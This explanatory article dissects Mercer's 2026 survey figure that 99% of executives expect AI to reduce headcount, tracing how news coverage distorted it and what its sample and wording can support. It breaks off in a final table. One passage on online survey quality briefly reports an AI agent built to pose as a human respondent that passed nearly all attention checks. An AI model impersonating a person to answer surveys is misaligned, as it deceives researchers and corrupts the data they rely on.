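# Mercer's survey finding that 99% of executives expect AI to reduce headcount

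## The Mercer survey and its 99% figure

Global Talent Trends is a yearly report by Mercer, a consulting firm that advises employers on their workforces. For the 2026 edition, Mercer surveyed about 12,000 people around the world, including 825 senior executives. Of those executives, 99% said they expected that within two years artificial intelligence (AI) would lead to at least some reduction in headcount, the number of people an organisation employs. The figure spread through the news in late May 2026, sometimes as a stronger claim than Mercer's. Gizmodo's headline, for example, was *99% of CEOs Expect AI-Driven Layoffs in the Next Two Years*, but not all the executives were CEOs, and headcount can fall without layoffs.

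### Mercer and its yearly report

Since 1959, Mercer has belonged to Marsh, an insurance broker and professional services firm with yearly revenue of $27 billion and more than 95,000 employees. Mercer handles Marsh's business in health benefits, retirement, investments, pay and other workforce matters. It sells advice on the future of work, the subject of the report. The report's main recommendation to employers is to redesign jobs around AI.

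The company names changed between the survey and the headlines about it. In October 2025 the parent company, Marsh McLennan (2025), announced that it would call itself Marsh from January 2026 and that its four businesses would start to follow in 2027. But in August 2026 Marsh (2026) announced that Mercer would take the Marsh name on 1 September, and the business is now Marsh People and Investments. The web edition of the report, Marsh's *Global Talent Trends 2026* (2026), therefore has a different company name on it from the press releases, though they describe the same survey.

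The survey is in its 11th year, according to Mercer's *Investors Say Companies Combining Human and AI Capabilities Gain a Competitive Advantage* (2026), the press release for the full report. Mercer (2018) drew on more than 7,600 people in 44 countries, while the 2026 edition covers more people from fewer places. In 2025 Mercer surveyed only heads of human resources (HR), 1,892 of them, according to its *Global Talent Trends 2025 Highlights* (2025). That is probably why the 2026 report compares its results with those from 2024. For instance, the share of employees who say they are thriving at work fell from 66% in 2024 to 44%.

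Marsh prints no earlier value beside the 99%, so a reader cannot tell whether executives have become surer of cuts or have felt this way for years. Large forecasts may not be new in this series. In the 2018 edition, Mercer reported that 53% of executives expected at least one in five roles in their organisation to disappear within five years. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since a role can disappear while the person who held it moves to another, but one role in five is a much larger forecast than "at least some".

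### Who answered

Mercer questioned four groups, and Marsh gives the size of each:

- 9,250 employees
- 1,650 HR leaders
- 825 C-suite leaders
- 100 investors

That makes 11,825 people, which Mercer rounds to 12,000. "C-suite" means a company's most senior managers, such as the chief executive (CEO) and the heads of finance, technology and people. Their titles usually begin with "chief". Marsh does not say how many of the 825 were CEOs.

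The report attributes the 99% to "executives". The 825 C-suite leaders are the only group that fits the word, so the figure describes only them, and they are 7% of the sample. An article that puts "99%" next to "a survey of 12,000 people" implies a base about fourteen times too large. If all 825 answered the question, about 817 expected a reduction and, allowing for rounding, between 5 and 12 did not.

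Marsh's *About the research* (2026) lists respondents from 16 geographies and 16 industries. Thirteen of the geographies are single countries: Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The other three are the Middle East, the Nordics, and Singapore with South East Asia. The industries include carmaking, chemicals, construction, insurance, retail, healthcare and higher education. They do not include public administration, although governments are large employers.

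An outside company, which Marsh does not name, surveyed the 825 people online over about a month in September and October 2025. How well they represent executives in general depends on how the company recruited them, which is discussed below.

### What the executives said

Marsh lists the finding among its key insights for senior leaders, reporting that 99% of the executives expect AI to cause "at least some headcount reduction" within two years. Just before this, Marsh makes the stronger claim that almost all organisations "will undergo significant design changes" in that time, including AI-related headcount reduction. The survey supports the claim about what executives expect, but not the claim that these changes will happen, because the executives could be wrong or could later decide against them.

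Marsh does not define headcount reduction alongside the figure, so it is safest to read the term in its ordinary sense of any fall in the number of people an organisation employs, whatever the cause. Three other terms describe how such a fall happens or how a firm avoids one.

A *layoff* is when an employer ends the job of someone who did not choose to leave. *Attrition* is the steady loss of workers who resign or retire, and a firm that stops replacing them shrinks without dismissing anyone. *Redeployment* is moving an employee to different work in the same organisation.

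Suppose a firm employs 1,000 people, 50 of whom process invoices. In an ordinary year 50 people from other departments resign or retire, and the firm hires 50 replacements, so it stays at 1,000. Then it brings in AI, and a year later it employs 950. It could have got there in any of these ways:

| How the firm shrinks | Laid off | Left by choice | Moved to other work | Hired | Headcount after a year |
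|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layoffs | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 950 |
| Attrition | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 950 |
| Attrition with redeployment | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 950 |

With layoffs, AI takes over the invoices and the firm dismisses the 50 clerks, but it still replaces everyone who leaves other departments. With attrition, AI saves a little time in every department, so the firm doesn't need to replace the 50 leavers. With attrition and redeployment, AI takes over the invoices and the clerks move into the leavers' jobs.

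An executive who foresaw any one of these could truthfully tell Mercer that AI would lead to some headcount reduction. Only layoffs force anyone out of a job. In the other cases, the loss falls on people outside the firm, the 50 it would otherwise have hired. They will never appear in a count of layoffs, and most of them will never know they would have been hired.

A firm can redeploy people without shrinking its workforce. If the firm creates 50 new jobs and moves the clerks into them, while still replacing its leavers, it still has 1,000 people at the end of the year. Mercer reports that 65% of executives in the survey thought AI would cause 11% to 30% of their workforce to need redeployment or reskilling within two years. (Reskilling is training for different tasks, with or without a change of job.) In the firm of 1,000, that would be 110 to 300 people, more than twice the 50 who disappear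 from the payroll in the example. Mercer also advises redeployment. Marsh's *Reinvent for a human advantage* (2026), the report's chapter on redesigning work, recommends breaking jobs into tasks, working out which tasks AI can take over or assist with, and then putting people where their skills are needed.

Sellers (2026), in *Marsh looking to cut even more costs*, reported in October 2026 that Marsh itself had begun to "harvest some attrition", meaning that it was not replacing some people who leave. The company plans to have fewer jobs in the middle and back office, and executives say the savings will pay for new producers, the insurance trade's name for people who bring in business. A Marsh executive could therefore agree that the company was reducing headcount without having layoffs in mind, and while it was hiring in another department.

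### From the fieldwork to the headlines

Mercer released its results in stages. Mercer's *As organizations race to adopt AI in 2026* (2026), a press release of 14 January, gave preliminary findings from one of the report's four themes as large employers prepared for the annual meeting of business and political leaders at Davos. Mercer had promised the full results for February and released them on the 25th. Neither press release mentions the 99% figure, so readers had to open the report to find it. Wide news coverage of the figure began only around 25 May, three months later.

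The May 2026 coverage thus came after the report, and the answers are older still. Executives answered in September and October 2025, so the "next two years" they spoke of end in autumn 2027. A person who first met the figure in the May coverage would naturally count forward to May 2028. *Casi todos los ejecutivos prevén recortes de personal por IA* (Pinzón Lemos, 2026) presented the survey to readers of the Colombian newspaper La República on 9 September, and counting from that date would lead to September 2028, almost a year too late. As of early December 2026, about fourteen of the twenty-four months have passed.

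### The findings beside the 99%

Under the same heading as the 99%, Marsh reports that 98% of executives plan to change their organisation's design in the next two years. AI probably doesn't explain why this figure is so high, because it was nearly as high before ChatGPT came out. In May 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT's release, Mercer's *Despite Bold Agenda for Change* (2017) reported that 93% of organisations planned a redesign in the next two years. A year later, Mercer put the share at 95% for companies in the United States.

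"Design changes" is also a wide category. O'Cull and Welsh (2018), in *Talent and Rewards Trends*, a slide presentation by two Mercer consultants, show how Mercer put the question then: "How are you planning to change your organization design over the next two years?" The wording half assumes that a change is coming. The slides also break down the answers:

- 41% planned to move support functions into shared services, so that one central team does the work for several divisions
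- 33% planned to flatten the structure, which means fewer layers of management
- 31% planned to decentralise authority
- 31% planned to eliminate roles, functions or departments

These percentages add up to more than 100%, so executives could apparently choose more than one answer. On the same slide, 93% had some redesign in mind, but fewer than a third were planning to eliminate anything. The 2026 question may have different wording and options. Even so, a plan to redesign the organisation is poor evidence of a plan to employ fewer people.

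Although 99% of executives expect AI to reduce headcount, 54% name talent scarcity, a shortage of people with the skills they need, as the top outside force on their people plans, ahead of the spread of digital technology and economic shifts such as tariffs. Mercer calls this a paradox and explains that AI may let an organisation do the same work with fewer people, while the new roles it creates call for skills that too few people have. HR leaders report the same shortage, with 59% saying their main difficulty is attracting people with vital digital skills.

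That explanation is plausible, and it affects how to read the 99%. If 99% of executives expect AI to reduce headcount and 54% worry about finding staff, at least 53% hold both views. These executives probably expect "some headcount reduction" in certain jobs and trouble filling others, since people who worry about finding staff can hardly want fewer workers of every kind.

The word "top" in the 54% figure should be read with some caution. Elsewhere in the report, Marsh writes that 63% of executives see redesigning work for AI as the people initiative with the greatest return, and that 57% say the same of better workforce data. These shares add up to 120%, so executives must have been able to choose more than one initiative, and Marsh described common choices as if they were first choices. The 54% may have been produced the same way. If so, it is the share of executives who counted talent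 scarcity among the main forces affecting their plans, and "top" means only that more executives chose it than any other force.

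## Tracing the headline back to the report

Marsh reports that 99% of the executives expect AI to bring "at least some headcount reduction" within two years. As the figure spread in May and June 2026, journalists changed who expected what, and by when. Most of the changes made the finding sound more certain or more drastic. Some articles also attached two other claims to the survey: that workers aged 22 to 27 are most at risk, and that fear of AI is the reason fewer employees are thriving. The age claim probably comes from other research, and the survey can't show why fewer employees are thriving.

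### The order of coverage

Some of the earliest May coverage came from Japan. PR Times' *Workers' Confidence Hits Record Low Amid AI Job Displacement Fears* (2026), dated 22 May, summarises a report by the news magazine Nikkei Asia and quotes a Mercer Japan executive speaking at a press conference. It says 99% of "senior management" believe AI will lead to "at least some workforce reduction", which is close to Mercer's own wording.

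The technology site TechSpot also covered the survey. *Fewer Employees 'Thriving' Amid Rise of AI*, a Financial Radars news brief that draws on TechSpot, reports that executives expect "at least some layoffs", so the change from headcount reduction to layoffs came early. In *99 Percent of CEOs Are Preparing to Lay Off Workers*, an article for the technology site Futurism, Wilkins credits TechSpot with covering the report first. TechSpot may have been the first technology site to do so, but Nikkei Asia had published its story by 22 May. Mashable ran the figure about 25 May, and People Matters, a site for HR professionals, cites Mashable but gives the figure as "more than 99%".

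Some of these outlets clearly drew on each other's articles. Like the Futurism article, IBTimes UK's *Workers Fear AI Layoffs After 99% of CEOs Back Aggressive Expansion Plans* credits TechSpot, makes the same mistake about where the executives were, and ends with the same examples, including the head of Shopify and the managers who let chatbots choose whom to fire. The 99% figure comes from one survey, however many sites repeat it, and two sites that share an error may both be relying on a single article.

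### From "executives expect" to "CEOs are preparing"

Gizmodo and Tom's Hardware both put "CEOs" in their headlines. The Tom's Hardware article, *Survey reveals that 99% of CEOs now expect AI-driven layoffs*, later quotes Marsh's sentence and correctly attributes the expectation to executives. IBTimes UK's June article, *99% of CEOs Expect AI Layoffs by 2028* (2026), uses both terms in one sentence, reporting that a survey of 825 C-suite leaders found that 99% of CEOs expect a reduction.

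The share among CEOs alone was probably still high. If 200 of the 825 executives were CEOs, and all the doubters (12 at most) were among them, 94% of the CEOs would still have expected a reduction. With only 100 CEOs, it would be 88%. The mistake has a bigger effect on how much power the respondents seem to have. A CEO can order cuts across a company, while a head of marketing may only be guessing what colleagues will decide, so "99% of CEOs" reads like an announcement from the people who will make the cuts.

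Several outlets changed the verb as well:

- In TechRadar's *'AI alone is not enough'*, CEOs "are getting ready for layoffs" and business leaders "are preparing to cut staff".
- In Tech.co's *Study*, CEOs "are preparing to cut staff".
- In Moneywise's *99% of CEOs say they're planning AI layoffs*, "virtually every employer is planning to cut jobs".

All three articles also use "expect" or "expecting" in the text, so a careful reader could notice the mismatch without opening the report. An executive might expect AI to shrink the workforce because the tools keep improving or because competitors will force cuts, yet have done nothing to prepare, with no budget, timetable or list of jobs to cut.

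Marsh says that 98% of executives "are planning" changes to their organisation's design, but only that 99% "expect" a headcount reduction. Marsh is partly to blame for the confusion, because it puts both figures under a heading about what executives are planning. A journalist in a hurry could honestly misread the 99% as planning to cut headcount.

The 98% figure also changed. Wilkins writes that executives have "major" design changes in the works "around AI", but neither qualification is part of the figure. Marsh presents the plans as a response to social and economic forces as well as the pace of digital technology.

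Tech.co and Moneywise also reported the figure as a share of companies rather than executives. Tech.co wrote that "99% of businesses" expect a reduction, but Mercer counted executives, several of whom could work for the same employer. Mercer's own *Why a compelling employee value proposition is the new talent advantage* makes the same mistake, reporting the 98% of executives who plan design changes as 98% of organisations.

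Two outlets implied that executives' views had changed. Tom's Hardware called the 99% "unprecedented", and Nordqvist (2026), in *CEOs planning job cuts*, described a dramatic shift in attitudes. Either could be right, but Marsh gives no earlier figure to compare with the 99%. Nordqvist also says respondents expect layoffs "in their companies", whereas Marsh's sentence does not specify whose headcount will fall.

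Gizmodo's subheading exaggerates in a different way. It says CEOs doubt that humans and machines can "coexist in the workforce". This claim is based on the finding that only 32% of executives believe their workforce can "optimally combine" human and machine capabilities. The other 68% would include anyone who thinks their staff combine the two passably but not optimally.

### From "headcount reduction" to "layoffs"

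Nearly every headline replaces Marsh's "headcount reduction" with "layoffs", and most drop "at least some". This rewording probably misleads readers more than any other change. An executive who had only attrition in mind would expect no layoffs. Without "at least some", readers may not realize that the cut could be tiny.

The report contains a second version of the finding, which makes the news coverage look even odder. In Marsh's *Leap forward with insight* (2026), the chapter on workforce data, executives say AI "will lead to some headcount reductions within two years". The line appears in a list called "A ticking talent timebomb", alongside the share of HR leaders who expect 11–20% of their workforce to need redeployment or reskilling and the share of employees who plan to leave within a year. The headlines would lead a reader to expect a page about dismissals, but Marsh worries here that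 employers will run short of skilled people. It recommends more movement between jobs inside the firm and faster training.

Futurism's article makes a similar substitution further down. Wilkins reports that 44% of HR professionals think "always-on surveillance platforms" will become critical to managing staff. Marsh's *Recalibrate the value exchange* (2026) uses the term "always-on listening platforms", meaning systems that gather employees' views continuously instead of once a year. Wilkins has some reason for suspicion, since Marsh also describes software that collects information "without asking employees directly". But "surveillance" is Wilkins's judgement, and the article presents it as the HR professionals' answer.

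### A different country and a later deadline

Wilkins wrote that Mercer had polled "nearly 1,000 executives across the United States", and IBTimes UK repeated it. Mercer polled 825 executives in 16 places, including the United States. If they were split evenly, about 52 would be American. The brief based on TechSpot doesn't include this claim, which suggests that the mistake began at Futurism.

Changing the country makes the change to "layoffs" more believable, because American employers can dismiss people fairly easily. The law makes dismissals harder in France, Germany and Japan, where Mercer also surveyed executives. An executive there who expects a smaller workforce may well be thinking of retirements and unfilled posts.

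The executives' two years end in the autumn of 2027. Nordqvist, writing on 4 June, puts the layoffs "within the next twenty-four months", which runs to June 2028. The IBTimes UK headline of 21 June uses "by 2028", which is only a few months late if it means before 2028 begins. If it means at some time in 2028, it gives the executives' prediction up to a year longer to come true.

### Workers aged 22 to 27

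Three of the technology sites report that Mercer identified the age group most at risk. Tom's Hardware writes that the report "revealed" that professionals aged 22 to 27 face the highest risk of displacement. TechRadar writes that Mercer's data "indicates" that workers "aged up to around 27" might be affected most. Tech.co identifies the group as "those below the age of 27" and infers from this that entry-level and mid-level work is most at risk. None of them gives a percentage, quotes the report or says where in it the finding appears.

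The claim does not appear on the report's main page or in its chapters on redesigning work, workforce data, and relations between employers and employees, and none of these breaks down the risk of job loss by age. Marsh's *What's top of mind in 2026* (2026), the page that collects the report's parts, also links to a fourth chapter, a conclusion, a printable version and four supplementary reports. Any of those could include a breakdown by age, so it remains unclear whether Mercer ever made the claim.

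A more likely source of the mix-up is Gizmodo's article, which moves from Mercer's survey to a survey by "yet another consulting firm" about cuts to early-career jobs, and then to other studies, which it says show the grimmest job market for 22-to-27-year-olds since the worst of the pandemic. Two paragraphs later it returns to Mercer. A writer who skimmed the article could easily mistake the age range for one of Mercer's results. Moneywise separates the sources and attributes the age range to a report by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which found that the job market for this group "deteriorated noticeably" in the first quarter of 2025.

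If the range came from the New York Fed, it describes how hard young people were finding the job market in early 2025, months before Mercer surveyed anyone. It does not show whose jobs executives expected AI to remove.

The mix-up also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Tom's Hardware follows the supposed Mercer finding with a survey of CEOs by the consulting firm Oliver Wyman, which did ask about junior roles, and introduces it as "confirming the trend". But there is no Mercer finding about young workers for that survey to confirm. The two firms also share an owner, Marsh.

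### Whether fear of AI explains the fall in thriving

Mercer asks employees how much they feel they are thriving at work. Marsh says the score fell from 66% in 2024 to 44% in the latest survey, the lowest since Mercer first asked the question in 2018. According to Gizmodo, anxiety about losing jobs to AI "is to blame".

Employees have become more anxious about AI. The share who list losing their job to AI among their biggest worries about the future of work rose from 28% in 2024 to 40%. The share worried about their skills staying relevant rose from 17% to 47%, according to Mercer's January press release. In the same survey, 62% of employees said leaders underestimate AI's emotional impact, and only 19% of HR leaders said they consider it when introducing new technology. Still, Marsh reports that 83% of employees expect AI and automation to improve how their job is done within two years.

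Thriving fell while worry about AI rose. The worry may have caused the fall, but two surveys two years apart cannot show that it did. Anything else that got worse between 2024 and 2025, including prices, politics and the job market, could explain the results just as well. The cause could also run the other way, since people already doing badly at work may worry more about losing their jobs.

It would help to know whether the worried employees are the ones who are not thriving, and the totals don't reveal that. Take 1,000 employees who match the 2026 results, so that 400 are worried about AI and 440 are thriving. Both of these cases fit:

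| | Thriving among the 400 worried | Thriving among the other 600 | Total thriving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong link | 0 (0%) | 440 (73%) | 440 |
| No link | 176 (44%) | 264 (44%) | 440 |

Even a strong link would not prove that worry was the cause. A better test would be to follow the same employees for several years and see whether those who began to worry about AI then stopped thriving, while others in similar jobs with similar pay did not.

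The sizes of the changes give another reason for doubt. Worry about losing a job to AI rose by 12 percentage points, while thriving fell by 22. If everyone added to the worried group had stopped thriving because of it, 10 points would remain unexplained. The 28% who were already worried in 2024 may have become more so, which could account for some of the rest. The communications firm Edelman (2026) found a smaller rise in a broader fear. In its survey, 77% of employees worldwide worried about losing their jobs to causes such as automation, offshoring, a lack of training or tariffs, only 4 points more than in August 2024. Edelman asked different people a different question, but its result does not suggest a sudden rise in fear large enough to cut thriving by a third.

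Mercer's own explanation is broader than Gizmodo's. In the chapter on employers and employees, Marsh blames combined anxiety over the cost of living, geopolitical uncertainty and "remaining relevant in the age of AI". More employees chose pay than AI as their biggest concern about the future of work, with 52% naming pay that does not keep up with the cost of living. Marsh also defines thriving as "prospering in terms of health, wealth and career", so an employee whose pay has fallen behind prices is thriving less by definition, with or without AI. Tom's Hardware leaves out the financial part when it describes the measure as the share of workers who "feel good at work".

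Gizmodo's link between AI and the fall in thriving has a basis in Marsh's summary for senior leaders. The summary puts the fall under a line about a depleted workforce "anxious about AI-driven job displacement" and doesn't mention the cost of living. Anyone who read only the summary would suspect that AI was the main cause. The fuller explanation, with its three causes, is more plausible, but it is also Mercer's interpretation, and two surveys can't establish what caused the fall.

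### Checking a headline of this kind

A reader can catch most of these errors in a few minutes by checking the original report, usually starting with its methods page.

- **Who answered?** Find the group that matches the noun in the headline, and its size. If the headline has "CEOs" and the report has "C-suite leaders", the figure belongs to the C-suite leaders.
- **When?** Look for the dates on which people answered, and count any "next two years" from then. The date of the article is irrelevant.
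- **Where?** Check the list of countries. A result from 16 places may not hold in any one of them.
- **In what words?** Search the report for the number and compare the verb and the noun with those in the headline. Search for any claim that comes without a number too, such as an age group. If it isn't there, look for another study in the same article.

The last check works best with the questionnaire, because the sentence in a report is already a summary of the question and its answer options.

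## What the question and the sample can support

Marsh does not print the survey question beside the 99% figure, and the missing wording limits what the figure can support more than the sample size does. With 825 respondents, random sampling error would move the result by only about a percentage point. But depending on the wording, the executives could be forecasting deep cuts or hardly any.

### The missing question

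Marsh gives the wording or format of some questions, but the 99% figure has no note explaining either. By comparison, one chart includes the question employees answered, "To what extent do you feel you are thriving in your work?", and footnotes explain that the top priorities of HR leaders and executives come from lists of 22. Marsh also doesn't state how large a reduction the executives expect, either in its overview or in its chapter on redesigning work.

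Any further detail is most likely to be in Marsh's downloads, which include a printable version of the report and a supplement on each of its four themes. The supplement on redesigning work, which Marsh describes as "a deeper analysis" of how organisations are using AI, seems the most likely to have a chart of expected cuts. Anyone basing a decision on the 99% figure should check there or ask Marsh for the questionnaire.

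The sentence in the report is a poor substitute for the survey question, because Mercer's writers paraphrase freely. The finding that 32% of executives have confidence in their workforce's ability to work with machines appears in three versions, and the executives can't have answered all three. In the report's overview, they are confident that the workforce can "optimally combine" human and machine capabilities. In the chapter on redesigning work, Marsh changes this to "effectively combine", which is less demanding. Meier (2026), writing for Mercer's website on international assignments, says the executives believe that they themselves can design the best mix of human and machine skills.

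Without the question, a reader can't settle several points that would change the meaning of the 99%:

- Whose headcount did the executives have in mind? They may have answered for their own company, their industry or employers in general.
- Did they count jobs that AI adds? If AI removes 40 jobs from a retailer's call centre and creates 60 in its warehouses, AI has led to "some headcount reduction" in one department while the company has grown.
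- Could they choose "no change", "an increase" or "don't know"? If Mercer offered only different sizes of reduction and a single "none", an unsure executive would probably have picked a small reduction.

### How "at least some" adds up to 99%

Mercer may have used a banded question, in which respondents choose a range such as "none", "1–10%" or "11–20%". The share who expect at least some reduction would then include everyone who chose a range other than "none", so an executive who expects a 1% cut would count the same as one who expects a 40% cut.

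Here are three invented groups of 100 executives, all of which would produce Marsh's figure:

| Expected reduction | Cautious group | Mixed group | Drastic group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1–10% | 90 | 50 | 5 |
| 11–20% | 8 | 30 | 24 |
| 21–30% | 1 | 15 | 40 |
| More than 30% | 0 | 4 | 30 |
| Total expecting at least some | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Average expected reduction | about 6% | about 13% | about 26% |

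On average, the drastic group expects cuts four times as deep as the cautious group does, but executives in both groups count the same toward the 99%. The averages use the midpoint of each band, and 40% for the top band.

In a large company, "none" is also a very strong claim. Suppose AI had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of eliminating any particular job within two years, independently of the others. A firm of 5,000 people would lose five jobs on average, and the chance of losing at least one would be over 99%. In a firm of 200, the chance would be 18%. So an executive at a large company could believe that AI will barely affect the workforce and still be right to reject "none".

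It would therefore help to know how large the 825 executives' employers were, but Marsh's account of the 2026 method doesn't include this. Mercer did publish employer sizes for the HR leaders it surveyed in October 2024, in seven bands from fewer than 500 employees to over 20,000.

The choice of bands can change the answers. Schwarz, Hippler and colleagues (1985), in *Response Scales*, asked German adults how much television they watched each day. Some chose from a scale that ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours". Others chose from a scale that started at "up to two and a half hours" and went up from there. On the first scale, 16% reported watching more than two and a half hours; on the second, 38% did. People seem to treat the middle of a scale as normal and place themselves in relation to it. If Mercer offered one "none" and five sizes of reduction, the list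 would have suggested that a reduction was normal.

The same survey found that 98% of executives plan to change their organisation's design, and part of the breakdown behind that figure is public. Education21's *Mercer’s Global Talent Trends 2026 Report on India* (2026) gives worldwide shares for three of the changes: 59% plan to simplify reporting lines, 49% to create self-organising teams and 44% to flatten hierarchies. If executives chose each one independently, 88% would have chosen at least one of the three, and four more options with 35% each would bring the total to 98%. Real answers overlap more than that, since people who want simpler reporting lines often want flatter hierarchies too, but the example shows how plans with much less support individually can add up to a near-unanimous total.

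Investors were also nearly unanimous. Meier reports that 97% of them say weak skills-based models, which organise work around people's skills instead of fixed jobs, would harm the value of an investment. This figure describes only 100 people, and it probably combines several answers too, because Marsh's chapter separates investors whose investment would suffer from those who "would not invest at all".

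### What the 65% suggests about the format

Mercer seems to have asked executives to choose from bands of percentages. The best evidence is its finding that 65% of executives expect AI to require redeployment or reskilling for 11% to 30% of their workforce. People who estimate a percentage freely tend to give round numbers such as 10% or 25%, so a range that starts at 11% looks like part of a list of options such as 1–10%, 11–20% and 21–30%. Marsh's chapter on workforce data gives a separate share for HR leaders who expect 11–20%, which suggests that the 65% combines two neighbouring bands.

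It would have been natural for Mercer to ask about headcount reduction in the same format, perhaps in the next question, but only the questionnaire could confirm that it did. Mercer could instead have asked executives to agree or disagree with a statement, or to tick the effects they expected from a list.

The 65% is also a merged figure, which leaves the average expectation very uncertain. Mercer does not say how the other 35% answered. If all of them expected no redeployment or reskilling, and the 65% were at the bottom of their range, the average would be about 7% of the workforce. If the 35% expected it for everybody, and the 65% were at the top of their range, the average would be over 50%. The true average is surely somewhere in between, but a reader can't work out where.

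Even with complete answers, this figure could not show the size of the cuts, since a company can redeploy or retrain people without reducing headcount. At least 64% of the executives must have expected both some headcount reduction and redeployment or reskilling on this scale, because the two shares, 99% and 65%, add up to 164%. Not all of the executives saw saving on staff as AI's main purpose. According to Education21, 42% of executives worldwide expected its primary role over the next two years to be transforming the business and driving innovation. At least 41% must have held that view while also expecting some headcount reduction.

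### The margin of error

A 95% confidence interval shows how far the true share might differ from 99% because of chance in who happened to be in the sample. For shares near 0% or 100%, statisticians often prefer the Wilson interval, since the simpler textbook method can give limits above 100%. For a share *p* among *n* people, the limits are:

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

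Here *z* is 1.96, the value for 95% confidence. With 817 of the 825 executives expecting a reduction, the middle of the interval is 98.8% and the margin is 0.7 points, so the interval runs from about 98.1% to 99.5%. Because Marsh rounded the percentage, the number of executives not expecting a reduction could be anywhere from 5 to 12. The intervals for those counts together cover a slightly wider range, from 97.5% to 99.7%.

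So if Mercer had picked its executives at random, the sample would be easily large enough. But the formula accounts only for random sampling error. It assumes that every executive had the same chance of selection and that one person's answer has no bearing on another's. The first assumption is the bigger problem, because nobody has a complete list of the world's executives to draw from. The second could fail if several respondents worked for the same company and had sat through the same planning meetings.

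The margin is also much wider for a single country. Education21 reports that 650 of the participants were from India. If 7% of them were executives, as in the whole survey, about 45 Indian executives took part. Even if all 45 expected a reduction, the Wilson interval would extend down to 92%. For the finding that 80% of India's C-suite plan to simplify reporting lines, the margin would be about 12 percentage points either way.

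### Who answers online surveys

Survey companies like the one that ran Mercer's survey usually recruit from opt-in panels, which are pools of people who have signed up to answer surveys, often for small payments. Marsh does not say whether this company did so, or how it checked that the 825 respondents were executives.

Opt-in panels contain some people who answer carelessly or lie. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, examined more than 60,000 interviews from six online sources for *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* (2020). It looked for signs such as nonsensical replies to open questions and approval of everything on offer. In the sources that people could join by themselves, about 4% to 7% of respondents were bogus, compared with 1% in panels recruited from randomly chosen addresses. The usual checks caught few of them, as 84% passed a question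 designed to trap inattentive people and 87% passed a check for answering too fast. Bogus respondents leaned towards positive replies whatever the subject, so their answers didn't cancel out.

False claims are a particular danger in surveys of rare groups. In an experiment that Pew described in *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024), 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 said they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, when the true share rounds to zero. Most answers to a screening question can be honest even when most of the people who pass it are impostors, as the subtitle of *Lie for a Dime* (Chandler and Paolacci, 2017) points out. For example, a panel of 100,000 people might include 500 C-suite executives. If 2% of the others claim to be executives to get into a paid survey, 1,990 impostors pass the screening question along with the real executives, and about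 four out of five respondents are fake.

A careful provider can do much better than that by checking work email addresses, professional profiles or telephone numbers. Some do, and Mercer's may have. But AI has made checking harder. For *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that took surveys while posing as a person and passed 99.8% of attention checks. There is no evidence that software or impostors answered Mercer's survey, but Marsh's short account of the method gives readers little basis for ruling it out.

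Impostors could have inflated this figure only a little. If half the 825 respondents were impostors and all of them predicted a reduction, the 8 or so doubters would all be among the 412 real executives, and 98% of the real executives would still have expected a reduction. For the share among real executives to be as low as 90%, about nine in ten respondents would have to be impostors who all predicted a reduction.

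Careless clicking would have lowered the figure. If 5% of the 825 respondents had picked at random from six options, one of which was "none", about 7 would have chosen "none", nearly as many as Mercer found in total. Either few respondents clicked at random, or almost every attentive respondent expected a reduction, or the format made "none" difficult to choose.

People also tend to agree with whatever statement a survey puts to them. *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (Schuman and Presser, 1981) describes an experiment in which half the respondents saw a statement that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and about 60% agreed. The other half saw the reverse statement, and 57% agreed. Since the two groups were alike, at least 17% would apparently have agreed with either. An effect of that size could lift a share of 85% close to 100%, but it couldn't turn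 an even split into near-unanimity. The effect also tends to be weaker among more educated people, a group that probably includes most executives. If Mercer used bands instead of a statement, this problem mostly goes away and the choice of bands matters more.

My arithmetic above covers only the 825 executives who took part, and the rest of the world's executives could be less unanimous. The head of a large company may be less likely to join a survey panel than the finance chief of a firm with 80 employees, and people who follow AI closely may be more willing to finish a questionnaire about it.

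### Mercer's commercial interest

Mercer earns money when employers redesign their workforces, and its advice looks more urgent if nearly every executive expects AI to shrink headcount. Marsh recommends investing in "AI-powered skills intelligence platforms", and Mercer promotes the report on a services page next to TAAP, its own AI-powered collection of HR data and tools. Meier uses the same survey to argue that employers should open international assignments to more of their staff. A summary that Mercer Marsh Benefits supplied to REBA, an association for pay and benefits professionals, ends with "Contact us today". In that summary, Mercer Marsh Benefits also gives 57% as the share of executives who expect the greatest return from redesigning work, while Marsh gives 63%. In the report, 57% is the share for better workforce data, so someone probably copied the wrong number.

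However, Mercer does not clearly have an interest in exaggerating job cuts. Marsh tells employers not to start from how technology could "eliminate human work". Jesuthasan (2026), in *Your future workforce already works for you*, complains that executives talking about AI too often focus on cutting jobs and hiring people with digital skills. Jesuthasan leads Mercer's work on business transformation, and a firm that sells redeployment has little to gain from clients who simply dismiss people. Mercer also left the 99% out of both its press releases, which would be odd if the number were designed to sell its services. In January it led instead with the claim that employers were missing "intentional work redesign".

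The survey's long history is some reason to trust it. A firm that repeats a survey for so long has a reputation to protect, and readers can compare new results with old ones, although Marsh gives no earlier result for the 99%. Mercer's *Workforce 2.0* (2024) drew on over 12,200 people in 17 geographies and 16 industries, much the same scale as in 2026. Marsh also discloses when and where the survey took place and how many people in each group answered. That is enough to correct most of the errors in the news coverage, but Marsh doesn't disclose the question or how respondents were recruited and checked.

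Many of the findings are unflattering to Mercer's clients, but this is weaker evidence of independence than it looks, because poor results can give clients a reason to hire a consultant. Only 51% of executives think their organisation is well prepared to succeed with humans and machines working together, down from 65% in 2024, and Mercer reports that just 30% of leaders rate their organisation's digital agility as high. HR departments, which are natural customers for Mercer, do worse still. Only 27% of executives believe their HR team advises them effectively on workforce risks, and 8% see HR as a strategic part of the business, which gives HR departments with such a reputation a strong reason to buy help.

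The commercial interest is a good reason to want the questionnaire, but it gives little reason to suspect that Mercer made up the answers. If it had any influence, it more likely affected which questions Mercer asked and which totals Marsh chose to print, such as a total for "at least some" instead of a chart showing how much.

### Which claims the figure supports

| Claim | Does the 99% support it? |
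|---|---|
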